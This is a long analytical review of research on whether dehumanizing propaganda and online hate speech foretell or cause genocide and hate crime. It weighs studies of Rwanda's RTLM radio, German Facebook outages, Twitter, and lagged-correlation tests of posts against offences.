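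Propagandists in all three countries used motivational imagery. Germans favoured typhus and lice, and Rwandan extremists favoured snakes and cockroaches. In 1993 the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* wrote that a cockroach cannot give birth to a butterfly. A Nazi pamphlet of 1944 asked who could come to an agreement with a parasite. Both comparisons imply that no settlement is possible and that children are as dangerous as soldiers. They also let a government present its victims as both feeble and deadly. Scott Straus observed that states need great power to commit genocide, yet tend to commit it when their leaders feel that their survival is at stake. Owen thinks that vermin imagery reconciles these observations, because it portrays victims as a deadly threat that can still be crushed, like a snake.

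The evidence that such language caused killing is weaker than the evidence that it was present. Some perpetrators said it influenced them. For example, the Serbian paramilitary leader Branislav Lainović said he beat up Muslims and Croats because of a novel about atrocities against Serbs. Owen treats such testimony as anecdotal. Within each country, more of this language tended to accompany more exterminatory violence, but Owen could not quantify the relationship from the surviving records.

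Monitors might have only a short time to act. Owen found a long build-up of dehumanizing imagery only in Germany. In Rwanda it appeared suddenly in public speech in the early 1990s, and most Serbs in Yugoslavia seem not to have shared such views even at the end of the 1980s. Audience size could also mislead monitors, because the most extreme outlets often had few direct readers or listeners, but their stories spread further as rumours. Statements by leaders and military commanders were a better guide, because these people had the power to turn their words into policy.

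Monitors would also have to decide how extreme language must be before they flag it. Savage's (2009) thesis, *Genocidal Dehumanisation as a Discursive Strategy in the Modern Era*, describes genocidal dehumanization as one end of a continuum, so there may be no natural threshold.

### Twenty cases and twenty themes

Saucier and Akers (2018) make the widest comparison in *Democidal Thinking*. Democide is their term for a government's systematic killing of large numbers of civilians. They chose 20 cases from the past 225 years, from different continents and kinds of regime, including the French Terror, Stalin's purges, the Belgian Congo, Argentina's "Dirty War" and the expulsion of the Cherokee from their land in the United States. Akers collected 403 pages of statements that revealed how leaders and officials thought about the violence, and Saucier then read them for recurring themes.

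Twenty themes appeared in at least half of the cases, and ten of those appeared in at least two thirds. These ten included dehumanization, talk of cleansing, warnings about internal enemies, hostility to foreign influence, calls for national unity, and the belief that everyone in a group shares a fixed nature. Nine cases, including Nazi Germany, Rwanda, Bosnia and Maoist China, had all ten.

Saucier and Akers propose turning the list into an index for monitoring politicians, officers and other people with a following. The estimated risk would rise with the number of themes a speaker used and how intensely they used them. This is broader than looking for animal metaphors or using a single variable for rulers' exclusionary ideology, as some forecasting models do. No one theme could set off an alarm, which matters because politicians everywhere call for unity and accuse opponents of treachery.

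But the index is only a proposal, and the study did not test whether it predicts anything. The statements came from before and during the killing, so some themes may reflect governments defending what they had already done. Akers also selected passages relevant to violence from people known to have ordered it, so the search was bound to find justifications for violence, which are the first theme on the list. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how often the themes occur in ordinary political speech, and that common ones would produce many false alarms if used alone.

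### Does toxification give a more exact warning?

Neilsen (2015), in *‘Toxification’ as a more precise early warning sign for genocide than dehumanization*, proposed toxification (speech that portrays a group as a lethal threat) as a narrower sign because dehumanization also occurs in many settings without leading to violence. In Neilsen's account, dehumanization signals that killing members of the group may be permissible, while toxification signals that people have come to see it as necessary. Nurses who call a patient by a room number mildly dehumanize the patient, but they don't see the patient as a lethal threat. Owen's motivational dehumanization is nearly the same idea as toxification, with more attention to the speaker and audience.

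The German case partly fits the proposal. In the passages about Jews, words related to health, purity and death all became more common before July 1941, but threat words such as "attack" and "crisis" were more frequent after the killing began than before.

In Rwanda, the timing was worse for early warning. The Human Rights Research Center's *Splitting Hairs to Prevent Genocide* (2022) describes a thesis by Holly Scala, who expected toxifying language to increase sharply in the months before the genocide began in April 1994. Instead, it rose steeply in the middle of the year, as the extremists were losing the war to the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front. Owen's finding that such imagery spread in the early 1990s doesn't contradict this, since the language could have been widespread before April and still have peaked later. But a system that responded to sharp increases would have given its strongest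 warning weeks after the massacres started.

A narrower sign also misses more cases. In Saucier and Akers's sample, disease metaphors and claims that "our people" faced annihilation each appeared in at least half but fewer than two thirds of the cases, so they were less common than dehumanization. Owen found little such language in two colonial genocides, in California and Australia. The Native population of California fell from 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870 through disease, starvation, forced labour and massacre. Settlers there mostly likened their victims to pigs, wolves and other wild beasts, and settlers in Australia described Aboriginal people mainly as animals to clear from the land. Owen may be right that this was because the killers wanted territory and did not see themselves as fighting for survival, but a system built on toxification would still have missed both genocides.

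Toxification is also hard to label consistently. Textbooks give "cockroach" as the standard example of dehumanization, while the Human Rights Research Center classifies it as toxification because of its deadly connotations. If people disagree about the best-known term, a classifier trained on their labels will be unreliable on the terms they label differently.

### The cases without a massacre

Like Stanton and Benesch, these researchers started from atrocities that had happened, so they could not count false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 country-years, ten come just before a mass killing, and vermin and disease imagery is widespread in all ten. If the imagery is also widespread in 50 of the other 990, an alarm based on it would be correct one time in six, but if it is widespread in 400 of them, the alarm would be correct only one time in 41. Historical studies of the ten would look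 the same in both cases.

Owen chose Germany, Rwanda and Yugoslavia partly because international trials had left large collections of evidence, much of it translated. No tribunal translates the radio broadcasts of countries where a threatened massacre never took place, which makes it harder to include those countries for comparison.

A proper test would select countries by a rule that doesn't depend on whether mass killing followed, such as including every country with a civil war or a coup since 1990. Researchers would collect the same kinds of speech from each country and discard anything dated after any killing began. They would then hide the names of people and places and give the texts to coders who did not know what came next. The sample would need plenty of countries where leaders called a minority a disease and no mass killing followed. An alarm would count as false if no mass killing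 occurred within a fixed period, say three years.

Saucier and Akers made a limited attempt at this by examining four leaders or governments that might have taken revenge on their opponents but did not: Nelson Mandela in South Africa, Lech Walesa in Poland, Corazon Aquino in the Philippines and George Washington after the American Revolution. They found hardly any of the 20 themes, which suggests that leaders don't use them in every crisis. But Mandela is easy to distinguish from Hitler, and a monitoring system would have to judge leaders who do use violent language. Washington is the closest of the four to such a leader. During the war he called the Iroquois wolves and suggested exterminating them, though his orders were to raze their villages and take prisoners. He also called Americans loyal to Britain pests, but stopped using the word after the war, when he could have taken revenge on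 them.

Owen examined two cases in which similar rhetoric did not lead to genocide. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American, British and Canadian media often compared terrorists, and sometimes Muslims in general, to rats, snakes and cancer. One study that Owen cites lists more than 70 such headlines from American and British news outlets. Discrimination and attacks on mosques followed, but no campaign of extermination. In Tel Aviv in May 2012, the Israeli politician Miri Regev called Sudanese migrants "a cancer in our body" at a rally. A crowd attacked African migrants and smashed shop windows, and in a later survey 47 per cent of Israelis agreed with the remark. A forecast of mass killing based on Regev's remark would have been wrong, although a warning of a riot would have been correct.

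These two hand-picked examples are too few to estimate a rate of false alarms, and Owen knew how both had turned out. In the thesis, Owen also allows that such rhetoric might lay the groundwork for later violence. Without a time limit, any failed warning could be excused on the grounds that the violence has yet to come.

Owen's explanation for the difference is more useful. In Germany, Rwanda and Bosnia, leaders described an enemy inside the country during a war or crisis that they said threatened the country's existence, and they saw no way to deal with that enemy except mass violence. In the other two examples, politicians mostly placed the danger abroad or at the border, and the state could respond with policing and immigration controls. If Owen is right, disease imagery is a much more serious sign in a country already in internal conflict.

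## Natural experiments with radio and social media

Rwanda in 1994 had both conditions that Owen thinks make such language most dangerous. It was at war, and its leaders described an enemy inside the country. It also had a popular radio station that called for killing. The broadcasts alone can't show how many people would have killed without them, so economists have turned to natural experiments. In these, an accident such as a hill or a broken internet connection means that hateful speech reaches one place but not a similar place nearby. If violence then differs between the two, the speech is a likely cause.

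### Rwanda's hills

Hutu hardliners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993 and won a large audience with pop music, gossip and call-in shows. After President Habyarimana's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994, killing him, extremists seized power and RTLM became the voice of the new government. Its presenters called Tutsi cockroaches, described killing them as self-defence and made clear that the authorities would not punish the killers. By late July, at least 500,000 Tutsi had been killed.

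Simply comparing places with and without RTLM would be misleading, because the founders probably put the transmitters where they had the most supporters. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, avoided this problem by using differences in terrain. A hill between a transmitter and a village weakens the signal, so one village may receive a station that its neighbour can't. Engineers' software predicted reception for every 90-metre square of the country from the transmitters' positions and power and a detailed terrain map. From these predictions, he calculated the share of each village's area that could receive RTLM, which averaged 18.5 per cent.

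He measured violence by the number of people whom local *gacaca* courts later prosecuted for crimes in each village. The data cover 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages and distinguish organized violence, mostly by militias, from violence by individuals. The main regression was:

log(h) = β·r + controls + commune effect + error

Here h is the number of people prosecuted in a village, r is the share of the village with reception, and β is the effect of RTLM. The commune effect limits the comparison to villages in the same commune, the next administrative level up. The controls include distance to the transmitter and the village's altitude and ruggedness. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott also checked whether villages with better reception differed in population or in distance to roads, towns and the border,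 and found no significant differences.

Full radio coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage. Few villages had full coverage, so a more realistic comparison is an increase of one standard deviation (22.5 percentage points), which raised participation by 12 to 13 per cent.

Reception in neighbouring villages also affected militia participation, which was about 48 per cent higher where the share of people within 10 kilometres who could receive RTLM was one standard deviation higher. Reception further away had no detectable effect, and reception in neighbouring villages had no clear effect on individual violence.

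To estimate the national effect, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how many people the courts would have prosecuted if no village had received the station.

| | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect only | 77,269 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia violence, with spillovers | 77,269 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
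| Total, with spillovers | 509,826 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

Spillovers therefore account for more than 16,000 militia participants, nearly three times the direct effect. The total is very uncertain, because its standard deviation of about 21,000 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2 to 18 per cent of everyone prosecuted. It also depends on the assumption that the government would not have found another way to spread its message. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of about 50,000 deaths caused by RTLM is even weaker, because it depends on the assumption that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

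He used Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, to test whether the content of broadcasts mattered or only access to a radio signal. Its reception had no significant effect on violence. This is a weak test for total violence, because the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as RTLM's. The contrast is clearer for militia violence. But RTLM broadcast insults, rumours, threats and instructions together, so even a perfect comparison with Radio Rwanda could not isolate the effect of calling people cockroaches.

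### Straus's evidence from perpetrators and transcripts

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus doubts that the radio station RTLM started the genocide or drew in most of the participants. The killing took place across the country, but RTLM's signal probably did not reach all of it. Straus compared the dates when violence began in about two thirds of Rwanda's communes with four estimates of the station's range. None of the estimates matched the timing of the violence well, and under the one based on trial testimony, many places out of range were among the first to see killing.

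The most inflammatory known broadcasts also came late. Those the international tribunal cited in its judgment against RTLM's founders date mostly from 13 May onward, when most victims were already dead. This fits Holly Scala's finding that toxifying language peaked in the middle of the year. However, only four of the 34 transcripts Straus analyzed are known to come from the first month of the genocide, so some extreme early broadcasts may be missing. The tribunal listed about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed, nearly all in or around the capital, Kigali.

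In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether radio had led them to take part, 85 per cent said no. Nobody named radio as their most important reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person. The minority who said radio had incited them tended to have committed more violence and were more likely to have been leaders. Straus can't tell whether RTLM made these men more violent or whether the most violent men preferred to listen to it.

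### Which objections damage the estimate?

Most of Straus's evidence limits what the estimate of 51,000 means but doesn't contradict it. Yanagizawa-Drott compared levels of participation in a genocide that the government was organizing across the country, so his result would hold even if RTLM did nothing to start it. If RTLM caused 10 per cent of participation, other causes still account for 90 per cent. And a farmer recruited by a militiaman at a roadblock could truthfully say that radio didn't lead him to kill, even if the militiaman had joined because of RTLM.

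A more serious disagreement concerns the transmitters' power. Yanagizawa-Drott's data, from the government's broadcasting agency, list the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts and the Kigali transmitter at 100 watts. Straus cites a radio technician who testified that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, the software marked many villages as covered where nobody could hear the station. Such errors are more likely to hide an effect than to create one, but the national total would be based on an inaccurate coverage map.

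In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning, who worked for an American free-speech group, raises another objection to the map, arguing that a signal is a poor measure of who was listening. Studies from Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying radios to the fields and listening together in bars and markets. Most Rwandan farmland is on slopes, where reception tends to be better, so people from two villages with different coverage might have heard about the same amount. Others got the broadcasts second hand. For example, one militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

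Danning also notes that 34 per cent of households owned a radio, although only about 20 per cent of people had RTLM reception. This is weaker evidence, because Radio Rwanda reached most of the country and gave people enough reason to own a radio even without RTLM.

If signal and listening differed at random, the objection would not undermine the finding that RTLM increased violence, because random errors in measuring exposure usually pull an estimate towards zero. And if people without reception at home heard RTLM elsewhere, the calculation missed its effect on them and 51,000 could be too low. The estimate is seriously in doubt only if the errors are related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that the terrain may have biased the measure of reception by influencing whether families settled in valleys or on hillsides, but he does not show that this produced the result.

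The spillover estimates are more vulnerable to measurement error, since nearby reception could be a proxy for a village's own poorly measured reception. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that this would produce a coefficient of about 0.16, but the estimated coefficient was 2.04.

Danning then tested whether RTLM reception helps to predict violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to rank the rest. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4 per cent of the time when it included reception and 64.5 per cent when it did not. For militia violence, both versions scored 63.7 per cent.

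Danning takes this as a sign that the measure of listening is flawed. But the number of people prosecuted varied so much between Rwandan villages that a ranking could easily hide a real effect of 12 per cent. The test weakens the case for using reception as a forecast more than it weakens the causal estimate, because it measures whether reception improved predictions, and it did not. The test also concerns only where people would take part in a genocide, so it can't show whether broadcasts could have warned that one was coming.

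The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, whose work Danning cites, compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. This finding is harder to dismiss than the interviews, because comparisons between communes should also pick up spillovers between villages. But these comparisons don't isolate the differences in reception caused by hills, so other differences between communes could mask an effect. RTLM's coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and the rebels' advance cut the killing short. In earlier work, Nyseth Brehm did find that violence began sooner in communes with greater coverage, which conflicts with Straus's comparison.

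### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz used internet outages much as Yanagizawa-Drott used hills. They studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015. About two thirds of the incidents involved property damage, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks.

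They measured hostile speech by counting the posts each week that contained the word *Flüchtling* (refugee) on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), where users could write almost anything. They then estimated how many people in each municipality used the page and tested whether attacks rose more in places with many users when posts about refugees increased. The regression controlled for permanent differences between municipalities and for changes that affected the whole country in a given week.

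Attacks on refugees rose more between a quiet week and a heated one in municipalities with many users than in those with few. When the municipalities compared were one standard deviation apart in users, the extra rise was about 35 per cent of the average attack rate. The AfD's share of the vote did not explain the pattern. Posts on the same page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees, and the link weakened in weeks when Brexit or the European football championship dominated the news.

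Still, places with many users of a far-right page may differ in ways that a regression misses, which is why the outages matter. Müller and Schwarz identified 313 cases of a municipality having a severe internet outage in a given week. There were about 70 per cent fewer attacks in those weeks, and posts about refugees were no longer associated with more attacks in places with many users. Eight disruptions of Facebook itself had a similar effect, reducing attacks across the country by about 40 per cent.

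The results from local outages are based on very few attacks. At the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two attacks, so one or two more could have changed the result a great deal. When Müller and Schwarz assigned outages at random, 97 per cent of the random sets gave a weaker result than the real one. This makes coincidence unlikely, but it does not make the estimated size of the effect reliable. The Facebook disruptions affected many more potential attacks, but there were only eight disruptions.

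Müller and Schwarz describe Facebook as spreading and amplifying hostility that already had other causes. Notably for monitoring, they counted posts on a topic and did not try to identify dehumanizing ones. In the published version (2021), they add that right-wing posts were narrower in content and more loaded than news reports.

A later study of a German law found a much smaller effect. Since 2017 the Network Enforcement Act has threatened platforms with fines if they fail to remove hateful posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that the law made posts about refugees less inflammatory and reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure to the far right. Removing some posts is a much weaker intervention than cutting off the internet, so the two results don't contradict each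 other.

### Twitter and a music festival

Because outages last only days, Müller and Schwarz (2022) studied slower effects in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* by using an accident in Twitter's early history. The site took off at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and the home counties of people who joined during the festival still had more Twitter users years later. To account for the kinds of places the festival's followers come from, they compared these counties with the home counties of followers who had joined before it.

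Before Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, hate crimes followed similar trends whether or not a county had gained Twitter users in this way. Around the campaign, a county with one standard deviation more exposure to Twitter had a 32 per cent larger increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes. The rise was concentrated in counties where hate crimes were already more common.

Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted more anti-Muslim hate crimes over the next few days. News events could have prompted both, so Müller and Schwarz used the days when Trump played golf. He played on more than 90 days in 2017 and tweeted more about Muslims on those days. The tweets associated with golf still predicted hate crimes. This argument works only if golf days have no other connection with hate crimes, an assumption that is harder to defend than the one behind the festival design.

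The German and American studies cover hate crimes in countries with functioning police forces. They are evidence that online speech can increase attacks by individuals, but we can't tell from them whether it predicts mass killings, because neither country had one.

### Evidence from Africa and Asia

Studies of places where mass violence is more likely have often measured access to a technology rather than what people said on it, and their results vary a lot. According to Danning, three studies found that mobile phone coverage was associated with more violence in Africa. Other studies linked coverage to fewer attacks on government and coalition forces in Iraq, and to less violent conflict in Myanmar, where Facebook later became notorious for posts against the Rohingya. Radio ownership was associated with less collective violence in Africa. A forecaster therefore can't treat the spread of phones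 or radios as a danger sign without knowing what people are using them for.

A study of Russia is a closer parallel to the Twitter study. Müller and Schwarz cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who used connections to the founder of the social network VKontakte to explain why it became popular in some places before others. VKontakte's popularity predicted xenophobic attitudes and ethnic hate crimes.

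A monitoring program might also have to recognize posts that provoke violence without dehumanizing the victims. In November 2017 a mob burned Hindu homes near Rangpur in Bangladesh after reports that a Hindu man had insulted the Prophet Muhammad on Facebook. *Violence originated from Facebook* (2018) describes an account with a name resembling his that was only two months old and already had 288 friends. The local police chief said officers found no insulting post on the man's own page. Influential local people spread the accusation before the attack. Whoever wrote it, the alleged post insulted the majority's religion, so it would have fallen outside the scope of a classifier for speech that dehumanizes Hindus. This single incident has no comparison group, so it can't show how often such accusations lead to violence.

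### Persuasion, coordination and lead time

Speech can increase violence by persuading people to hate or fear a group. It can also coordinate people who are already willing to attack, by telling them whom to look for, where to go and whether others will join them. RTLM did both. Before April 1994 its broadcasters presented Rwandan history as the oppression of Hutu by Tutsi and accused particular Tutsi civilians of working with the rebels. During the genocide they gave the locations of people in hiding and read out the licence plates of cars in which people were trying to escape.

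Yanagizawa-Drott can't separate the two effects, but the militia results look more like coordination. Militia violence did not increase with small amounts of coverage and rose sharply only where much of a village could receive RTLM. This pattern is uncertain because only 104 villages had coverage over at least half their area, but we would expect it if men joined when they knew others were hearing the same call. Some of Straus's interviewees said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. The spillovers fit his account of armed groups that moved from place to place and recruited men in person.

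Evidence from Nazi Germany gives some support to the idea that propaganda persuades people. According to Danning, Maja Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic radio propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews in areas with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had been rare. The same broadcast could therefore be a much stronger warning sign in one region than in another.

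Other messages are hard to place in either category. RTLM's presenters made it clear that killers would go unpunished, which could change listeners' behaviour without changing their opinion of Tutsi. The presenters also warned that Hutu who refused to take part would be treated as accomplices of the enemy, and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of moderate Hutu.

Persuasive speech could give warning long before an atrocity, but it is a poor guide to when the atrocity will begin. RTLM was on the air for nine months before the genocide, and someone who raised the alarm in autumn 1993 would have been right. But nothing in the persuasive broadcasts alone indicated that the genocide would begin the following April. Such speech is most useful for adjusting estimates of a country's risk over roughly the next year, so it has to improve on what a structural model already predicts.

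Speech that coordinates attacks is much more specific, but it leaves only hours or days to respond. In the Rwandan commune of Maraba, killing began the day after the new president visited, and most of the local Tutsi were dead within four days. The visit was a clear sign of danger, but a program that monitors broadcasts would have missed it because it happened in person. Coordination over the radio often came after killing had begun, so detecting it would not count as a success in a test of whether forecasters can predict onsets.

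Monitoring broadcasts could still help people respond. A monitor who heard a name or a licence plate could try to warn the person identified, even if the broadcast contained no dehumanizing words. Roméo Dallaire, the UN commander in Rwanda, asked for foreign help to jam the radio station RTLM. The US Defense Department estimated that jamming it would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, partly out of concern for Rwanda's sovereignty and free speech. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate makes a stronger case for jamming the station than for using its broadcasts to predict when a genocide will start.

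## Whether online hate rises before or after offline violence

The studies of Rwandan hills and German internet outages suggest that hateful speech can increase violence. A forecaster also needs the speech to rise before the violence does, early enough and clearly enough to notice. Researchers test this by comparing counts of hateful posts with counts of attacks over the same period. Most of these studies cover hate crimes in Western Europe and the United States, and the results conflict.

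### How lagged tests work

Hate crimes tend to come in waves, so last week's count already gives a fair idea of this week's. The usual test therefore checks whether earlier posts improve on a prediction made from earlier crimes alone. With two weeks of history, the model is:

y_t = a + b₁·y_{t−1} + b₂·y_{t−2} + c₁·x_{t−1} + c₂·x_{t−2} + e_t

Here y_t is the number of crimes in week t, x is the number of hateful posts, a is a constant and e_t is random variation. The b terms measure how strongly past crimes predict present crimes, and the c terms measure how strongly past posts predict them. The researcher fits the model with and without the posts. If leaving them out makes the fit significantly worse, statisticians say that posts "Granger-cause" crimes, after the economist Clive Granger. The researcher then swaps the two series to test whether past crimes help predict posts. Both tests can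 find an effect, which would be a sign of feedback between posts and crimes.

The name is misleading, because the test establishes only what came first. De Kock and Hovy (2026), in *Triggered*, ran it on weekly word counts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and from Reddit's main news forum. Increases in the words "flu", "Italy" and "planes" on Stormfront came before increases on Reddit. It is hard to believe that white supremacists got Reddit users talking about flu. More likely, both groups were reacting to the Covid pandemic and Stormfront reacted slightly sooner. (These three results also failed a check for patterns that the model had missed.)

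If a terrorist attack provokes furious posts that night and assaults on Muslims the following week, the posts will seem to predict the assaults even if none of the assailants read them. Posts can also seem to precede an assault that actually happened first if police record the assault two weeks late.

A rise in hateful posts before violence can help warn of it without causing it. But forecasters would already know about the terrorist attack from the news, so the posts would have to improve a forecast that already included the attack. A significant Granger test doesn't guarantee that improvement, because researchers normally evaluate the model on the same weeks they used to fit it.

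### Spain: speech usually came first

The most encouraging results come from Spain. *From online hate speech to offline hate crime* (Arcila Calderón, Sánchez Holgado and colleagues, 2024) compared Twitter and Facebook posts with internal police records of hate crimes from 2016 to 2018. The researchers scored the posts for hatred, toxicity (roughly, how abusive the language was) and sentiment, and ran 48 models to predict daily or weekly crimes against migrants and against LGBT people. In most cases speech came before crime. The best model accounted for 64 per cent of the variation (R²) in crimes against migrants, and the best for crimes against LGBT people accounted for 53 per cent.

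Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model using only the previous weeks' crimes and the time of year had reached 60 per cent, the posts would have added four points. The paper's abstract gives no such comparison. It also doesn't make clear whether the 64 per cent refers to weeks excluded from the training data. A strict test would fit the models to data from 2016 and 2017 and then predict 2018. Picking the best of 48 models also tends to exaggerate performance, because the best model's advantage is partly luck. The figures are therefore weak evidence that the posts improve prediction, though the finding about timing is a reason to investigate further. Arcila Calderón and colleagues call inflammatory language a possible leading indicator but do not claim that it causes crime.

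Toxicity predicted crimes better than hatred did. If that holds elsewhere, a program that looks only for dehumanizing speech might do worse than one that measures abusive language in general. Facebook posts were better predictors than tweets, weekly models did better than daily ones, and national models did better than those for Madrid. The weekly and national models may have done better partly because random ups and downs cancel out in larger totals. But a national forecast is of little use to police deciding which streets to patrol.

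### London and Los Angeles: more hate in the same places

In *Hate in the Machine*, Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2019) looked at where hateful tweets and hate crimes occurred as well as when. They divided London into 4,720 small census areas and collected 21.7 million tweets with a location attached, from eight months between August 2013 and August 2014. A classifier with 89 per cent precision and 69 per cent recall flagged 294,361 of the tweets, or 1.4 per cent, as hateful on grounds of race or religion. Over the same months the police recorded 6,572 racially or religiously aggravated offences, which included violence, harassment and criminal damage.

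Places with more hateful tweets had more offences, even after the researchers adjusted for unemployment, education, age and ethnic make-up. Each additional hateful tweet in a month was associated with a rate of harassment offences about 0.4 per cent higher. The paper reports this as a 4 per cent increase for every 1,000 tweets, but its ratio of 1.004 per tweet gives about 4 per cent for every ten. A stricter model, which compares each area only with itself in other months, reduces the estimate to 0.8 per cent for every ten tweets.

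An average area had eight tweets a month, so ten extra would more than double the number. But the average area had only 1.4 offences of all kinds in the eight months, so an increase of 1 or even 4 per cent is a tiny fraction of one crime, too small for a police force to plan patrols around.

Adding hateful tweets to the model raised the share of variation it accounted for from 5 to 29 per cent for all offences together. But the model without tweets contained only census figures, which stay the same from month to month. It left out the previous month's crimes, so this comparison doesn't show whether tweets would improve on a forecast that the police could make from their own files.

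Williams and colleagues write that these models can determine whether speech comes before crime. However, they matched each month's tweets with the same month's crimes and reported no lagged term. An assault that set off angry tweets a few days later would therefore support the link as much as an assault that followed such tweets. They also thought it unlikely that online hate alone causes crime. Cardiff University's press release, *Increase in online hate speech leads to more crimes against minorities* (2019), left out this caution and made a causal claim in its title.

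Several members of the same team then tried the method in Los Angeles County with data from 2017 and 2018. In *Understanding Online Hate Speech as a Motivator and Predictor of Hate Crime*, Cahill, Migacheva and colleagues (2019) found weak and inconsistent links between hateful tweets and hate crimes. Hateful tweets about religion were associated with more religious hate crimes, but areas with more tweets flagged as anti-Black had fewer racist hate crimes. The classifier may have caused this odd result by flagging Black users' friendly uses of a racial slur.

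The researchers also found less hate speech than they expected. Twitter had banned hateful conduct in December 2015, and many of the worst offenders had left for sites such as Gab and 4chan. For monitors, a fall in the index might likewise mean only that a company has changed its rules.

### Britain: speech followed violence

Wiedlitzka, Prati and colleagues (2023), in *Hate in Word and Deed*, used lagged tests and found the reverse of the Spanish pattern. They compared 159,309 anti-Islamic tweets from across the United Kingdom with police records of Islamophobic hate in London over 53 weeks from February 2016. The records covered 1,246 offences and 1,239 incidents, such as verbal abuse, that fell short of a crime. Earlier incidents and offences helped to predict tweets (p = 0.009 and p = 0.014), but earlier tweets did not help to predict incidents (p = 0.342) or offences (p = 0.352).

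Wiedlitzka and colleagues call this rise in online hate after offline attacks "compound retaliation". In their account, news of an attack on Muslims makes hostility towards Muslims more prominent and seemingly more acceptable, so other people join in online. Late police records can't explain why the online hate came second, because delays in recording attacks would make the speech appear to come first.

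The evidence is still thin. The researchers looked back three weeks, but by three of the four standard criteria for choosing the number of lags, the best number was zero because earlier weeks were too weakly related to later ones. Tweets responded most in the same week as the offline hate, and weekly totals can't show which came first within a week. With only 53 weeks of data, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of tweets on crimes. The period also included the Brexit referendum, which may have increased both kinds of hate, and the researchers had too little data to control for it.

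This result is compatible with that of *Hate in the Machine*, because if tweets and crimes rise within days of each other, monthly data will show a link whichever comes first. The result is harder to reconcile with the Spanish study, though the two studies covered different countries, targets and platforms.

### How extremist attacks change online speech

Large attacks give clearer evidence that violence can increase hateful speech, because their dates are known and few people expect them. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, studied 13 attacks in 2016 and 2017. Eight were Islamist, such as the Manchester Arena bombing, and five were Islamophobic, such as the shooting at a mosque in Quebec City.

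The researchers collected 107 million tweets and 45 million Reddit messages that contained terms associated with hate speech or with opposition to it. For each attack, they used the previous 11 weeks, older data and the volume of news to estimate how often each term would have appeared over the next seven days if the attack had not happened. The effect of the attack was the difference between the real counts and that estimate:

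effect (%) = 100 × (actual total − predicted total) / predicted total

After Islamist attacks, the use of terms that threatened or intimidated Muslims and Arabs rose by an average of 10.1 per cent on Twitter and 6.2 per cent on Reddit. It generally rose more than the use of milder insults. These percentages understate the change because the researchers added 1,000 to every daily count to keep rare terms from distorting the results. Terms used to defend Muslims also became more common, so a program that mistook them for hate would have exaggerated the rise in hate.

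Islamophobic attacks had no consistent effect on the use of severe terms, which rose on both platforms after a van attack near a mosque in Finsbury Park, London, and fell on both after a shooting in Kansas. This does not fit well with compound retaliation, which predicts more anti-Muslim speech after attacks on Muslims. It fits better with ordinary revenge, in which people blame a whole group for what a few of its members did.

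De Kock and Hovy applied the same method to 36 events between 2018 and 2024, mostly far-right or misogynist attacks. They measured how many people posted and how often, but not how hateful the posts were. Activity on Stormfront rose significantly after nine of the events, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Only one event had a significant effect on Incels, a misogynist forum, even though several of the attackers had links to the incel movement. Monitoring only one extremist forum could therefore miss a clear reaction on another.

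They also tested the method on invented events placed three weeks before the real ones. With the usual 95 per cent threshold, as many as seven of the 35 invented events appeared to have an effect. With a 99 per cent threshold, at most two did, both dated May 2020, close to the murder of George Floyd. Olteanu and colleagues used a looser threshold of 90 per cent for individual terms, so some of the smaller changes they found may be false positives.

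Offline violence and online hate can each increase the other. An attack could prompt hateful posts that encourage a few readers to retaliate, and their attacks could then prompt more posts. After the Finsbury Park attack, for example, there were further attacks on Muslims. A surge in hateful posts after one attack might therefore warn of more violence. Some increase is normal, so an analyst would need to compare the surge with the reaction to earlier attacks of similar size to judge how serious it is.

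### Evidence from wars

Ethiopia is a harder test. *Silenced voices* (Ali, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the war that began in the Tigray region in November 2020 killed between 311,000 and 808,000 people in two years. People on several sides used dehumanizing words. *Influential Ethiopian social media accounts stoke violence along ethnic lines* (DFRLab, 2021) lists "cancer" and "weeds" among the terms that spread on social media after the fighting started.

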